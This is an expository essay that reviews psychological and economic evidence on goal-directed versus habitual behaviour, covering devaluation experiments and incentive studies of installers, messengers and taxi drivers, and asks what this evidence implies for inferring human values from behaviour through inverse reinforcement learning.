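# Evidence that people pursue goals, and what it implies for inferring human values from behaviour

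## What is goal-directed behaviour, and why would it reveal values?

Goal-directed behaviour is action someone chooses because she expects it to bring about an outcome she currently wants. For example, a woman might take an umbrella because the sky is dark, and leave it at home when the forecast improves. Psychologists contrast this with habit, in which a situation triggers an action through past repetition, whether or not the person still wants the result. Economists assume people behave in roughly a goal-directed way when they predict that a higher wage or a fine will change what people do.

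The idea also matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment researchers hope that a machine could learn what people value by watching what they do. This requires an assumption about how well people's actions serve their wants, because actions alone don't show what people value. The evidence that people pursue goals is the obvious source for that assumption, but how much of it the evidence can supply depends partly on what counts as pursuing a goal.

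### Same end, different means

William James compared Romeo with iron filings in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card even though a short detour would bring them to the magnet. Romeo heads for Juliet almost as directly, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart until something stands in the way. This suggests testing for a goal by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the means change while the outcome stays the same.

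Psychologists have since made the test more precise. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) counts an action as goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and the person wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson call a very similar pair of conditions the belief criterion and the desire criterion, which *GOALIATH* (2021) discusses. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If he wants the alcohol, another drink with the same effect will do. If his drinking depends more on the time and place than on any effect he wants from the beer, it is a habit.

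*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and ends up on that side with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the odds on the cheese were swapped, these probabilities would swap too, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the swap would go left. If instead the cheese odds stayed the same but the mouse slipped to the opposite side three times in four, a mouse that knew this should choose left, because it would then be more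 likely to end up on the right.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any plug could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would probably change its price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Someone who carries on as before because nobody told her about a change may still be pursuing a goal. Kenton and colleagues count human beings as agents because people usually adapt once they know that the consequences of their actions have changed, though they don't always do so.

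### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that appears to have a goal but fails the test for having one. The robot rolls forward, scanning its surroundings with a camera. Whenever the blue component of the image passes a threshold, it stops, fires a laser at the corresponding spot, and moves on. An observer would conclude that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

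Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram every time it enters the room, to no effect, whereas a machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Next he fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot now shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. It does not resist the fitting of the lens or correct its aim afterwards. A machine pursuing the goal could prevent the fitting, remove the lens, or leave it on and shoot whatever looks yellow.

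Alexander imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level understanding that knows exactly what holograms and lenses are. The robot still fires its laser at whatever registers as blue, because the module's knowledge does not control the laser. Knowing what an action will bring about makes the action goal-directed only if that knowledge controls the action.

Rewriting the goal as minimizing the blue that the robot's own camera registers does not work, because the robot should then welcome a lens that filters out blue, or point its camera at a white wall, and nothing in its program leads it to do either. Alexander considers a longer formula, with a clause to exempt holograms, but dismisses it as overfitting, which means tailoring the description to the cases already seen. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The goal of removing blue things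 belonged to whoever built it. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar view of the thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt, but designers who knew of the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. By their test, the thermostat is goal-directed only when considered together with the process that created it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that an observer can describe any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, such as a rock whose goal is to stay put. The result of the test would then depend on the frame of reference the observer picks. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, makes a similar choice part of the measurement. His score measures how goal-directed a system is with respect to a particular utility function (a numerical description of what the system might be pursuing), a class of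 such functions, or a set of variables.

Loopholes of this kind are easy to narrow in the human case if the observer names the outcome before changing the circumstances. A goal composed afterwards will always fit, but it can't be used to predict what happens after the next change. The observer must still choose among the outcomes that could reasonably have been named, and it can be unclear what a system wants even when it passes this test. In the discussion below Alexander's essay, Wei Dai replaced the robot with one that does plan ahead, but whose model of the world is a flat grid of cells with colours built into them. Since the real world is not such a grid, he asked what that robot actually wants.

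### Three meanings of "rational"

People who pursue goals sound rational, but the word is often confusing because it has several meanings. It can mean that a person is self-interested and aims at her own benefit. It can mean that her choices are consistent, so that a single stable ranking of the options could have produced them all. It can also mean that she is effective, so that what she does tends to bring about what she wants, whatever that is.

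Effectiveness, self-interest and consistency can easily occur separately. A nurse who compares hospitals, prepares carefully and gives a kidney to a stranger is effective without being self-interested. Alexander's robot is perfectly consistent, since it always fires at whatever registers as blue, but it is very bad at reducing blue once somebody changes the lens.

Commuters can also be consistent but ineffective. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters through the strike. Some of these people had made the same morning journey on all ten working days before it. A week after the stations reopened, commuters the researchers counted as disrupted were more likely than the others to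 be making a different journey, by 5.4 percentage points on the measure the researchers trust most and by 1.2 to 2.8 points on their alternatives. (For the higher figure, they counted everyone who left their usual journey during the strike, for whatever reason, so it may overstate the effect.) The commuters who kept a new journey could have returned to their old one, so the old one had presumably never been their best.

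They had not necessarily been foolish. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people search until they find something satisfactory and then stop, and stopping early can be sensible when searching is costly. But in the version of their paper published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems argue that search costs alone are unlikely to account for the poor routes.

Learning values from behaviour depends mainly on how effectively people pursue their goals. Self-interest hardly matters, because an observer could learn a generous person's values as readily as a selfish person's. Consistency matters as a clue to effectiveness. People don't have to be perfectly effective. The relevant claim is that they are partly rational, meaning that they pursue their goals better than they would by picking at random among the available actions, but make both random and systematic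 errors.

A driver who misses a turning in fog makes a random error, and such errors average out over many trips. The London Underground map causes systematic errors because it distorts distances. According to a calculation Larcom and colleagues cite, the correlation between distances on the map and distances on the ground is only 0.22. Covent Garden and Leicester Square stations are 260 metres apart, yet the 20-second train ride between them remained in high demand at £4.70. Some passengers may have had heavy bags, but an observer who allowed only for random error would have to conclude that the others took the train because they enjoyed the ride.

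### From a route to a reward function

Alignment researchers have terms for this problem that a commuter driving to work can illustrate. His policy is a full description of what he does in every situation, including which way he turns at each junction in any traffic. His reward function gives each state or action a number for how much he values it, so a route scores lower for lost minutes and higher for a pleasant view. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all his errors, such as mishearing a traffic report or never trying a shortcut. In symbols, *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy.

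Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for optimal behaviour, which amounts to assuming a perfect planner. Owain Evans, in a project summary for the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, objects that this assumption is typically false of people. He points out that people often plan routes worse than Google Maps does because they cannot compare as many paths.

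Suppose the commuter can take a main road, which needs 30 minutes, or a road along a canal, which needs 34. He takes the canal road. If his planner is perfect, the canal must be worth at least 4 extra minutes to him. Roadworks then stretch the canal route to 38 minutes and he stays with it, so it is worth at least 8. At 45 minutes he switches to the main road, so it is worth no more than 15. Goal-directed behaviour would reveal values in this way because each change in circumstances makes him weigh the canal against the extra time, and the point at which he switches shows how much he values it. If he acted purely from habit, he would have stayed on the canal road throughout, and his choice of route would have revealed nothing about his values.

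Suppose instead that he does not care about the canal and wrongly believes that the main road takes 40 minutes. He makes the same choices, staying at 34 and 38 and leaving at 45. Further observation might help here. If he keeps to the main road after the roadworks end, he had probably been mistaken, which is how Larcom and colleagues reasoned about the strike. But more observation can't resolve every such doubt, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a policy on its own is compatible with any reward function.

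Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied it to real journeys on a road network with hundreds of millions of segments. The researchers treated segments as states and turns as actions, and learned a reward for moving from each segment to the next. They then checked how often the best route under those rewards exactly matched the route the traveller took. Compared with a baseline that used travel time and hand-set penalties, exact matches rose by 24.1% for two-wheelers and 15.9% for driving. The worldwide driving figure rose from about 43 matches in every hundred trips to about 50.

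So people's routes carry information that a simple model of travel time misses, but it is harder to say whether the learned rewards are what travellers value. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and when a driver follows the app's suggestion, the route reflects the app's choice and not necessarily the driver's values. The researchers also discarded trips that contained loops, which treats loops as noise before any learning begins. A loop may be a wrong turning, but it may also be deliberate, as when a parent circles the block until the baby falls asleep.

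### The argument in steps

The case for learning values by observation can now be set out as follows.

1. People pursue goals, and they respond to incentives: they change what they do when the money, status or other return attached to an action changes.
2. So people are at least partly rational.
3. So their behaviour carries information about what they want.
4. So a system could learn their values by observing them.

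Experiments that test whether people act from habit or in pursuit of a goal are relevant to step 1, as are studies of how people respond to pay, fines and the chance of higher rank. Evidence about firms and other organisations is also relevant, although an organisation may pursue an outcome that few of its members want.

Step 2 infers from people's responses that they are partly rational. Showing that people react isn't enough to support this, because someone can react to a bonus and end up worse off by her own standards. It helps to have evidence on whether people's choices are consistent with one another, and on how those choices compare with the best available options, as in the Underground study.

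Step 3 is a modest claim, because even a bad planner's behaviour carries some information about what he wants. But his behaviour also depends on how he plans, and the example of the commuter by the canal shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Mathematical results about which reward functions fit a given policy are therefore relevant to the inference from step 3 to step 4, as are trials of methods that try to model people's mistakes.

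Step 4 also replaces "what they want" with "their values", which no amount of evidence about flexible means can justify. A smoker who finds his usual shop shut and walks a mile to another passes James's test as well as Romeo does, but he may also wish he had never started smoking.

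## Do people act for goals or from habit?

James's test doesn't show whether the smoker who walks a mile to another shop would stop going if he no longer wanted cigarettes. Psychologists examine this with outcome devaluation, in which they keep the situation the same, change what the person or animal wants, and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Making the food unwanted

The method began with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then put the rat off the pellets, either by letting it eat until it is full or by making it feel sick after eating them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers pellets, because a rat that received one could learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant. The rat can therefore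 rely only on what it already knows, which is that the lever used to bring pellets and that it doesn't want them now.

Rats with moderate training press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers, so their pressing is goal-directed. After extensive training, they keep pressing anyway, which psychologists call a habit.

Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty adapted the test for people in *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain* (2007). Nineteen volunteers in a brain scanner learned which actions brought them tomato juice, chocolate milk or orange juice. The researchers then gave each volunteer one of these drinks until they wanted no more, and offered the same choices again without delivering any drinks. According to Dolan and Dayan, the volunteers cut back specifically on the actions that had led to the drink they were tired of. They had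 trained only moderately, so they behaved as the moderately trained rats had.

In *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) tested whether long practice turns people's actions into habits too. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, while an abstract image showed which snack was available. Sixteen trained on one day and 15 over three days. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing, much as the overtrained rats had.

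### Attempts to train habits in people

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through long training, and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the equipment from one wrist and told the students that wrist was safe. Responses to its signal fell by 74% on average, and responses to the other wrist's signal fell by 2%. The extra practice made no significant difference. When the researchers used loud noises instead of shocks and gave one group 96 trials with each signal, responses to the harmless signal fell by 79%. In a third experiment, 43 people earned coins, some of which then became losses in a pretend stock-market crash. They were no worse at holding back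 responses they had practised 160 times than those they had practised 32 times.

The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, closely copied the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues. In New York, the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average during training, and the one-day group 1,897 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of, and the reductions were similar. The Amsterdam groups did the same after averages of 11,407 and 2,105 presses.

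A small difference in the instructions might explain the conflict with the earlier result. In New York and Amsterdam, participants heard at the start of every day that they didn't have to keep pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. The three-day group in the original experiment heard this only on the first day, two days before the test. The daily reminder may have kept the later participants thinking about what they wanted. The original one-day group may also have stayed flexible only because they had heard the instruction that same day, in which case the amount of practice didn't cause the difference between the original groups.

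*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews two further replications. Pool and colleagues ran the experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues put participants back in a scanner, because its noise and discomfort might encourage habit. Longer training made no difference in either replication. But both teams noticed that most participants hardly changed their pressing after the meal, however long they had trained. They concluded that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

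Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, and a person who is full now may like the idea of crisps later. In an earlier experiment, smokers who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes because they knew they would want them again. To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students earned equally valuable pictures of diamonds and gold bars until they saw a notice that one of the two would now cost them money. A statistical analysis sorted 71 students into a group that cut back sharply on the costly item. Most of the other 36 cut back too, but by less. The sharp responders made up 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one, so students with more practice tended to be more flexible.

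Students who still rated the costly item as relatively pleasant changed their behaviour less. The correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of students matched perfectly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These figures are fairly low, and the team had not planned the analyses in advance, so people probably persisted only partly because they still wanted the item. A notice about losing money may also prompt people to think about consequences in a way that a full stomach does not.

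This dispute shows how much the test depends on outside information. An experimenter can call an action a habit only if she already knows that the person no longer wants the outcome, but a system learning values from behaviour would still be trying to find out what the person wants.

Even if she knows this, the test does not show why the action persists. She may have a strong habit or weak control over an ordinary one. De Wit and colleagues raise this ambiguity about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding after the outcome has lost its value. Psychologists had read this as a sign of unusually strong habits, but in one experiment the patients' errors were associated with poor knowledge of which action led to which outcome, which suggests that their goal-directed control was impaired.

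### Habits in a hurry

If people can override their habits when they have time to think, a test without time pressure will miss those habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) that taught people to give a particular response to each of four stimuli. Some people practised in a single session and others over four days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. When people had very little time to prepare, those who had practised for four days gave the old response by mistake more often than those who had practised for one session. The difference disappeared when they had more time.

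This is good evidence that repetition builds up a tendency to respond, and that people usually suppress it when it no longer suits them. It is not quite a devaluation test, because the researchers changed which response was correct, not the value of the outcome. Hurrying people also does not always make them respond out of habit. De Wit and colleagues added a faster test at the end of their Amsterdam experiment, in which each image stayed on the screen for 0.8 seconds and participants had to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, they averaged about 22 presses for the preferred one and fewer than three for the other.

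Newer methods have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had people train during ordinary life by playing a game on their phones. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as it does in rats. Yet the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after about an hour, but its researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one experiment and 30% from another. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward it used to produce, but the test did not detect habits.

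### Planning and repeating what worked

Other researchers have tried to measure planning directly. In the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Each choice leads to one of two second stages, which can be pictured as a green room and a blue room. A leads to the green room in 70% of trials and the blue room in 30%, and B does the reverse. The chance of a reward in each room drifts over time, so people have to keep learning.

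Suppose a player currently values each room at 0.4. She chooses A, lands in the blue room by a fluke, and wins. She now raises her estimate of the blue room to 0.7. If she plans, she combines the values of the rooms with the odds of reaching them:

- value of A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49
- value of B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

She should therefore switch to B, which is the better route to the blue room. If she instead repeats whatever was followed by a reward, she values A more and chooses it again. Researchers call the planning strategy model-based, because it uses a model of where each choice leads, and the repeating strategy model-free.

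Daw's participants seemed to use both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free strategy predicts, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the room by the usual route, as the model-based strategy predicts. Many researchers took this as evidence that people have a planning system and a habit system that work side by side.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare objected in 2020 that the mixture may come from confusion about the task. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the choices became mostly model-based, with little sign of simple repetition. They also showed that an agent that always plans, but misunderstands the task, can produce data that look like a mixture. Suppose a player wrongly believes that choosing A improves her luck in whichever room she reaches. If she wins in the blue room, she has a reason to choose A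 again, but a researcher unaware of her belief would count that choice as mindless repetition.

It's also doubtful that the model-free score measures habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who scored higher on planning adjusted better after devaluation, while the model-free score was unrelated to how well they adjusted. But in an exploratory analysis from the phone game study, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and planning was associated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. The two-step task is therefore better evidence that people can plan than that they have a separate habit system.

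### Intentions over weeks and months

Laboratory training may be too short to produce the habits that matter in daily life. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there, whether or not it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not predict how much they ate. The cinema result resembles the behaviour of the overtrained rats more than any result from the five laboratory experiments does, and the difference between the two rooms suggests that the familiar setting was responsible.

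Over longer periods, researchers can also change people's intentions and then see what they do. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 such experiments, each of which randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Intentions therefore affect behaviour, but a fairly large change in intentions produces a much smaller change in behaviour.

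Habit explains some of the gap between what people intend and what they do, since intentions predict behaviour poorly when people have repeated it many times. But much of the gap may have other causes. A man who intends to go running but stays at home with a sick child has not carried out his intention, yet he is still acting for a goal. Others forget, or find that the gym has closed.

Psychologists have tried to narrow the gap with if-then plans, such as "if I finish lunch, I will go for a walk". In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, these plans disrupted a response that people had practised in the laboratory for five days, but did not break smoking habits. Habits can also help people reach their goals. *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, a trial protocol for people who have had a cancer diagnosis, notes that habits predict behaviour particularly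 on days when intentions are weaker than usual. Someone who walks every morning out of habit will keep walking on days when she doesn't much feel like it, and will probably be glad she did.

### Pursuing goals inefficiently

An action can be fully goal-directed and still be a poor way to reach the goal. *Resource-Rational Models of Human Goal Pursuit* (Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues, 2021) compared people with a model that pursued goals optimally in a complex, changing environment. People were substantially less efficient than the model and approached the task differently.

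Their behaviour fitted better with models based on resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited attention and planning ability. A resource-rational planner stops thinking when the likely gain no longer justifies the time and effort. This idea is easy to abuse, because a researcher who can choose how much effort to assign to thinking after seeing the behaviour could make almost any mistake look sensible. Prystawski and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing rival models, and the resource-rational ones also did better than simple rules of thumb that didn't weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits.

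People are also reluctant to give up a goal once they have chosen it. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe experiments in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had planned a route, a disruption moved them closer to the target they had not chosen. Switching targets would have been faster, but most people kept heading for the original one.

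The usual explanation for such stubbornness is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with something because they have already invested in it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that this effect cannot fully explain it. They cite a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the cost of each either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended to stay with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

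In another experiment that Holton and colleagues discuss, people made gradual progress towards a goal while the value of that goal and of the alternatives kept changing. Over time, they increasingly ignored changes in the alternatives but still reacted when their own goal lost value. They would therefore pass a devaluation test, but they missed better opportunities. The most committed people were the worst at reporting what the alternatives had looked like, which suggests that they had partly stopped noticing them. Passing up a better option therefore doesn't show that such a person values it less.

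Holton and colleagues think this stubbornness is often useful outside the laboratory. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can ignore all other recipes, is less likely to give in to a takeaway on the way home, and can ask a housemate to buy the pasta. A definite goal can also motivate people when the real benefit is remote or vague, as when footballers who play for their health spend the match trying to score. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments mostly show the drawbacks of persistence, and its benefits over a lifetime are much harder to measure.

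### How much is goal-directed?

In the laboratory, most people pass the devaluation test when they understand that the outcome has changed, no longer want it, and have time to respond. Under those conditions, even thousands of repetitions usually don't make them inflexible. Habit has more influence when people must respond almost at once or are in a setting where they have done the same thing for months. Nobody has run this test on a representative sample of everyday actions, so there is no good estimate of what share of them is habitual.

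Any such estimate would also depend on what counts as one action. Health psychologists distinguish a habit of starting an activity from a habit of carrying it out in a certain way. A woman may check the weather each morning to decide whether to cycle to work, then take every turning without thinking. Her trip is goal-directed even though each turning is a habit. If her office moved, she might set off for the new one and follow the old route out of habit, but she would probably turn round when she noticed.

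## How do people respond to money?

Devaluation experiments change what someone wants while keeping the situation the same. Economists usually do the reverse. They assume that people want money, look for a change in how much an action earns, and see whether behaviour changes too. Most of their subjects are workers, who have often done the same job for years and have had plenty of time to form habits.

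### Paying by the windscreen

Until January 1994, Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its installers by the hour. Over the next 18 months it moved them to a piece rate, averaging $20 for each piece of glass installed. Anyone whose piece-rate earnings for the week came to less than about $11 an hour received that amount instead. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers through the change. They fitted an average of 2.69 units a day under hourly pay and 3.23 under the piece rate. After adjusting for the month and year, because storms and heavy traffic break more windscreens, Lazear estimated the gain at 36%.

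Part of this gain came from a change in who worked at Safelite. Hourly pay didn't reward speed, so fast installers had a reason to look for jobs that did. The piece rate gave them a reason to stay and made the firm more attractive to others like them. Lazear separated this effect from extra effort by comparing each installer's output with his own earlier output. Measured this way, the gain was 20%, so a little over half of the total came from the same people doing more.

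Lazear's percentages are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases. Converted to ordinary percentages, 36% becomes about 43% and 20% about 22%. This probably explains most of the gap between his working paper and the published version of *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), which gives the total gain as 44%.

Paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the change, because people who took a lot of sick leave had left and the firm had hired people who took less. When Lazear compared each installer's sick leave before and after the change, it had hardly changed. The firm's total is therefore misleading on its own, since it could suggest that installers had started coming to work with colds that would once have kept them at home.

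### A pay rise for bicycle messengers

Safelite moved its lower-wage areas to the piece rate first, and its new managers were making other changes around the same time, so pay may not explain the whole gain. Fehr and Götte (2004), in *Do Workers Work More When Wages Are High?*, avoided this problem by assigning a pay rise at random. They studied bicycle messengers at Veloblitz in Zurich, who earned only a share of the revenue from their own deliveries. Messengers could sign up for as many five-hour shifts as they liked, and almost every day at least one shift went unfilled. During a shift they could earn more by cycling faster, following the radio more closely or lobbying the dispatcher for jobs. One group's share of revenue rose by 25% for four weeks in September 2000, and the other group's rose by the same amount in November.

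Fehr and Goette (2007) found in *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?* that the messengers worked substantially more while their share was higher. But their hours rose by a larger percentage than their total work, so they put less effort into each hour. This is odd, because the higher share also made each extra delivery worth more to them.

People who work more shifts may just be more tired. The other explanation is loss aversion, which means that falling short of a reference point hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases. A messenger with a certain sum in mind as a decent day's pay will push hard to reach it, then ease off. With a higher share, he reaches it sooner. Fehr and Götte measured the messengers' loss aversion in a separate experiment and found that only the loss-averse ones brought in less revenue per shift. This supports the second explanation, since loss-averse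 people have no obvious reason to tire more easily.

### Do taxi drivers stop at a target?

Economists have argued for almost thirty years about how New York taxi drivers decide when to stop work. Most drivers lease a cab for a fixed fee, usually for 12 hours, keep all the fares, and can go home early. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers set a daily income target and stop when they reach it.

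Working to a daily income target is an inefficient way to earn money. Suppose a driver stops each day once he has made $240. On a slow day he earns $20 an hour and works 12 hours, and on a busy day he earns $30 an hour and works 8, so he makes $480 in 20 hours. He would have made $500 in the same time by working 10 hours each day, and $520 by working 8 hours on the slow day and 12 on the busy one.

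The dispute is over the elasticity of a cab driver's hours, which is the percentage by which they change when his hourly earnings rise by 1%. A driver with a fixed target *T* who earns *W* an hour works *T*/*W* hours, so his elasticity is −1. Camerer and colleagues' preferred estimates for their two larger samples ranged from −0.93 to −1.31. Loss aversion can produce this pattern, but only when hourly earnings are in a middle range, where the driver stops at his target. If they are below that range, he quits before he reaches the target, and if they are above it, he works past the target.

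Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, repeated the analysis with about five million shifts by 8,802 drivers from 2009 to 2013. The earlier studies had relied on small collections of handwritten trip sheets, and Camerer and colleagues' largest sample had 1,044 shifts. Errors in such records can make the elasticity look negative when it isn't. If a driver takes $200 in 10 hours but his sheet shows 11, his hours look too long and his hourly earnings too low, at about $18 instead of $20. Farber therefore estimated each driver's opportunities from other drivers' hourly earnings on the same day. Camerer and colleagues had tried something similar, but with far fewer drivers. Farber found an elasticity of about 0.59, so a 10% rise in hourly earnings went with shifts roughly 6% longer.

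The average could hide a minority of target earners, so Farber also estimated elasticities for individual drivers who had worked at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. About 25% of the day drivers and 11% of the night drivers had negative elasticities, but only about 2% of the day drivers, and fewer of the night drivers, had elasticities below −0.25. New drivers' elasticities grew as they gained experience, and those with smaller ones were more likely to quit. As at Safelite, the apparent improvement was due partly to changes in individual behaviour and partly to turnover.

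Income targets don't explain why taxis are hard to find in the rain, though this was supposed to be everyday evidence for them. The idea was that wet weather brings more passengers, so drivers reach their targets early and stop work. Farber did find about 7% fewer cabs on the road in rainy hours. But drivers weren't earning more per hour, because slower traffic cancelled out the extra demand, so they can't have been reaching their targets sooner. He suggests that they went home because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

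Farber's large sample hasn't settled whether drivers work towards income targets. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that money earned recently makes a driver more likely to stop, while money earned early in the shift matters much less. They think drivers have a target that adjusts to their earnings after a delay. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* studied drivers in Singapore who lost income unexpectedly when passengers cancelled or failed to appear, and its results also supported income targets.

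*Rethinking Reference Dependence* (Buchholz, Shum and Xu, 2025) offers a simpler account of the New York data. A trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx brings in a large fare and leaves the driver somewhere with few passengers. Going home is then sensible, because the next hour will probably pay badly, but in the records it looks as if the large fare had satisfied him. Drivers also take more breaks later in a shift, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts and makes drivers seem to work longest when pay is worst. When the researchers simulated drivers who had no target and only weighed future earnings against the burden of working longer, the simulated data showed both patterns that others had attributed to targets.

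This probably explains much of the New York evidence. It less obviously explains the Singapore results, since a cancelled booking doesn't take a driver to an outlying area. Both camps treat drivers as pursuing a goal, but they disagree about whether the goal is a daily sum or earnings over a longer period. An observer who saw a driver stop after a $50 fare could conclude that he had little use for more money that day, or that he wanted it as much as ever but stopped because of where the fare had left him. As with the commuter on the canal road, the choice alone doesn't show which is true.

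A whole market also responds differently from a single driver. When New York raised fares by an average of 18% in September 2012, Buchholz and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of labour supply was only about 0.12, around a sixth of the figure for an individual driver whose own earnings change. A general fare rise affects how easily all drivers find passengers, so they may gain much less from it than the new fares suggest. A weak response to an official price change is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about money.

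### Pay compared with other motives

In *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope compared 18 ways of motivating people to do the same dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys, scoring a point for each pair. Workers whose pay didn't depend on their score averaged 1,521 points. Those paid one cent per 100 points averaged 2,029, and those paid ten cents averaged 2,175.

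Multiplying the piece rate by ten raised output by only 7%. This doesn't show that people hardly cared about the extra nine cents, because pressing keys faster gets much harder as people approach the limit of how fast their fingers can move. Even a worker who badly wanted the money could not have pressed many more.

Psychological motivators worked too, but less well. DellaVigna and Pope told some workers that many others had scored over 2,000 points, promised others that they would learn how they ranked, and told a third group that their work was valuable to the research. These groups averaged between about 1,740 and 1,850 points. Workers who earned money for charity averaged about 1,910, whether the charity received one cent or ten cents per 100 points. They seem to have cared more about giving something than about how much the charity got.

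The researchers also asked 208 academic experts to predict the results. The experts correctly predicted that the psychological motivators would help, but a sizeable share wrongly expected a very small payment to reduce effort. Workers paid one cent per 1,000 points still averaged 1,883 points.

### Gaming the scheme

In all these cases people worked harder or longer, more or less as the payer intended. Pay schemes also lead people to do things the designers didn't want, which is the most telling evidence that people are pursuing a goal. A person who games a scheme has worked out which actions bring the reward and found one that the designer overlooked. James saw the same flexibility in Romeo climbing the wall.

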